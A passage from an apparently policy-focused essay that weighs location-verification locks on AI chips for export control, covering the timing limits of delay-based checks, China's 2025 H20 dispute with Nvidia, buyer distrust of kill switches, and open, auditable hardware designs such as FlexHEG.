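Timing is another problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than computing a signature. If that time varied by just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the chip's distance would be:

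200 × 29 / 2 = 2,900 km

That is more than the distance from Singapore to southern China, so the run time would have to be extremely consistent for the check to rule China out.

Preparing the record would also take time, because the verifier should use each seed only once. One check a day for five years requires 1,826 seeds per chip. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording them would take almost 12 hours. Hourly checks would require nearly 12 days of recording per chip, during which the owner would get no revenue from an expensive processor.

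### The H20 dispute and reluctant buyers

Buyers of AI chips worry that a lock serves a foreign government, which console buyers rarely did. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. A news report that Schneier quoted says the regulator cited American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

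Nvidia strongly denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted by one of Schneier's readers, was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail. The timing suggests a political motive, since senators had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. A mere proposal for location checks was enough to let Beijing cast doubt on Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia said they had no such checks.

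Nvidia appealed to the same fear in opposing the bill, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that the text explicitly forbids such things. That overstates the clause, which says only that nothing in the bill requires them, and a cautious foreign buyer could reasonably notice the difference.

It is hard to tell how many sales a chipmaker would lose by adding a visible lock. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers had 41%. But Nvidia's chips had no location lock in those years, and American rules kept its best products out of China, so the decline is evidence about export controls in general rather than location locks.

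China would probably have turned to its own chips anyway. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that permission to buy H200s did not seem to be changing China's push for domestic technology, and the processors waiting in Hong Kong suggest the same. China also has sources other than Nvidia, which a lock on Nvidia's processors would not affect. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

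Buyers in South-East Asia or the Gulf are a more serious concern for American companies, because they could choose either side's chips. Tom's Hardware also suggests that other governments might demand their own tracking functions in return. But American rules may leave many buyers with little choice. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule extended licence requirements to five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A data centre there might accept a location check if doing so made a licence easier to get. CNAS made this argument in 2024, when it proposed that the government relax export limits for companies that built in the security features.

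Another answer to distrust is to let buyers inspect the mechanism. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes controls for AI chips that would be fully open source, auditable and able to withstand tampering by a state. A Chinese or Emirati engineer could then check the design for a hidden kill switch, but the buyer would still need assurance that the factory had built the chip as designed. If the chip also needed a licence that expires, an audit could not show whether a foreign government would renew it in a crisis. The buyer would then have the kind of dependence on that government that Ukraine's army had on Starlink.
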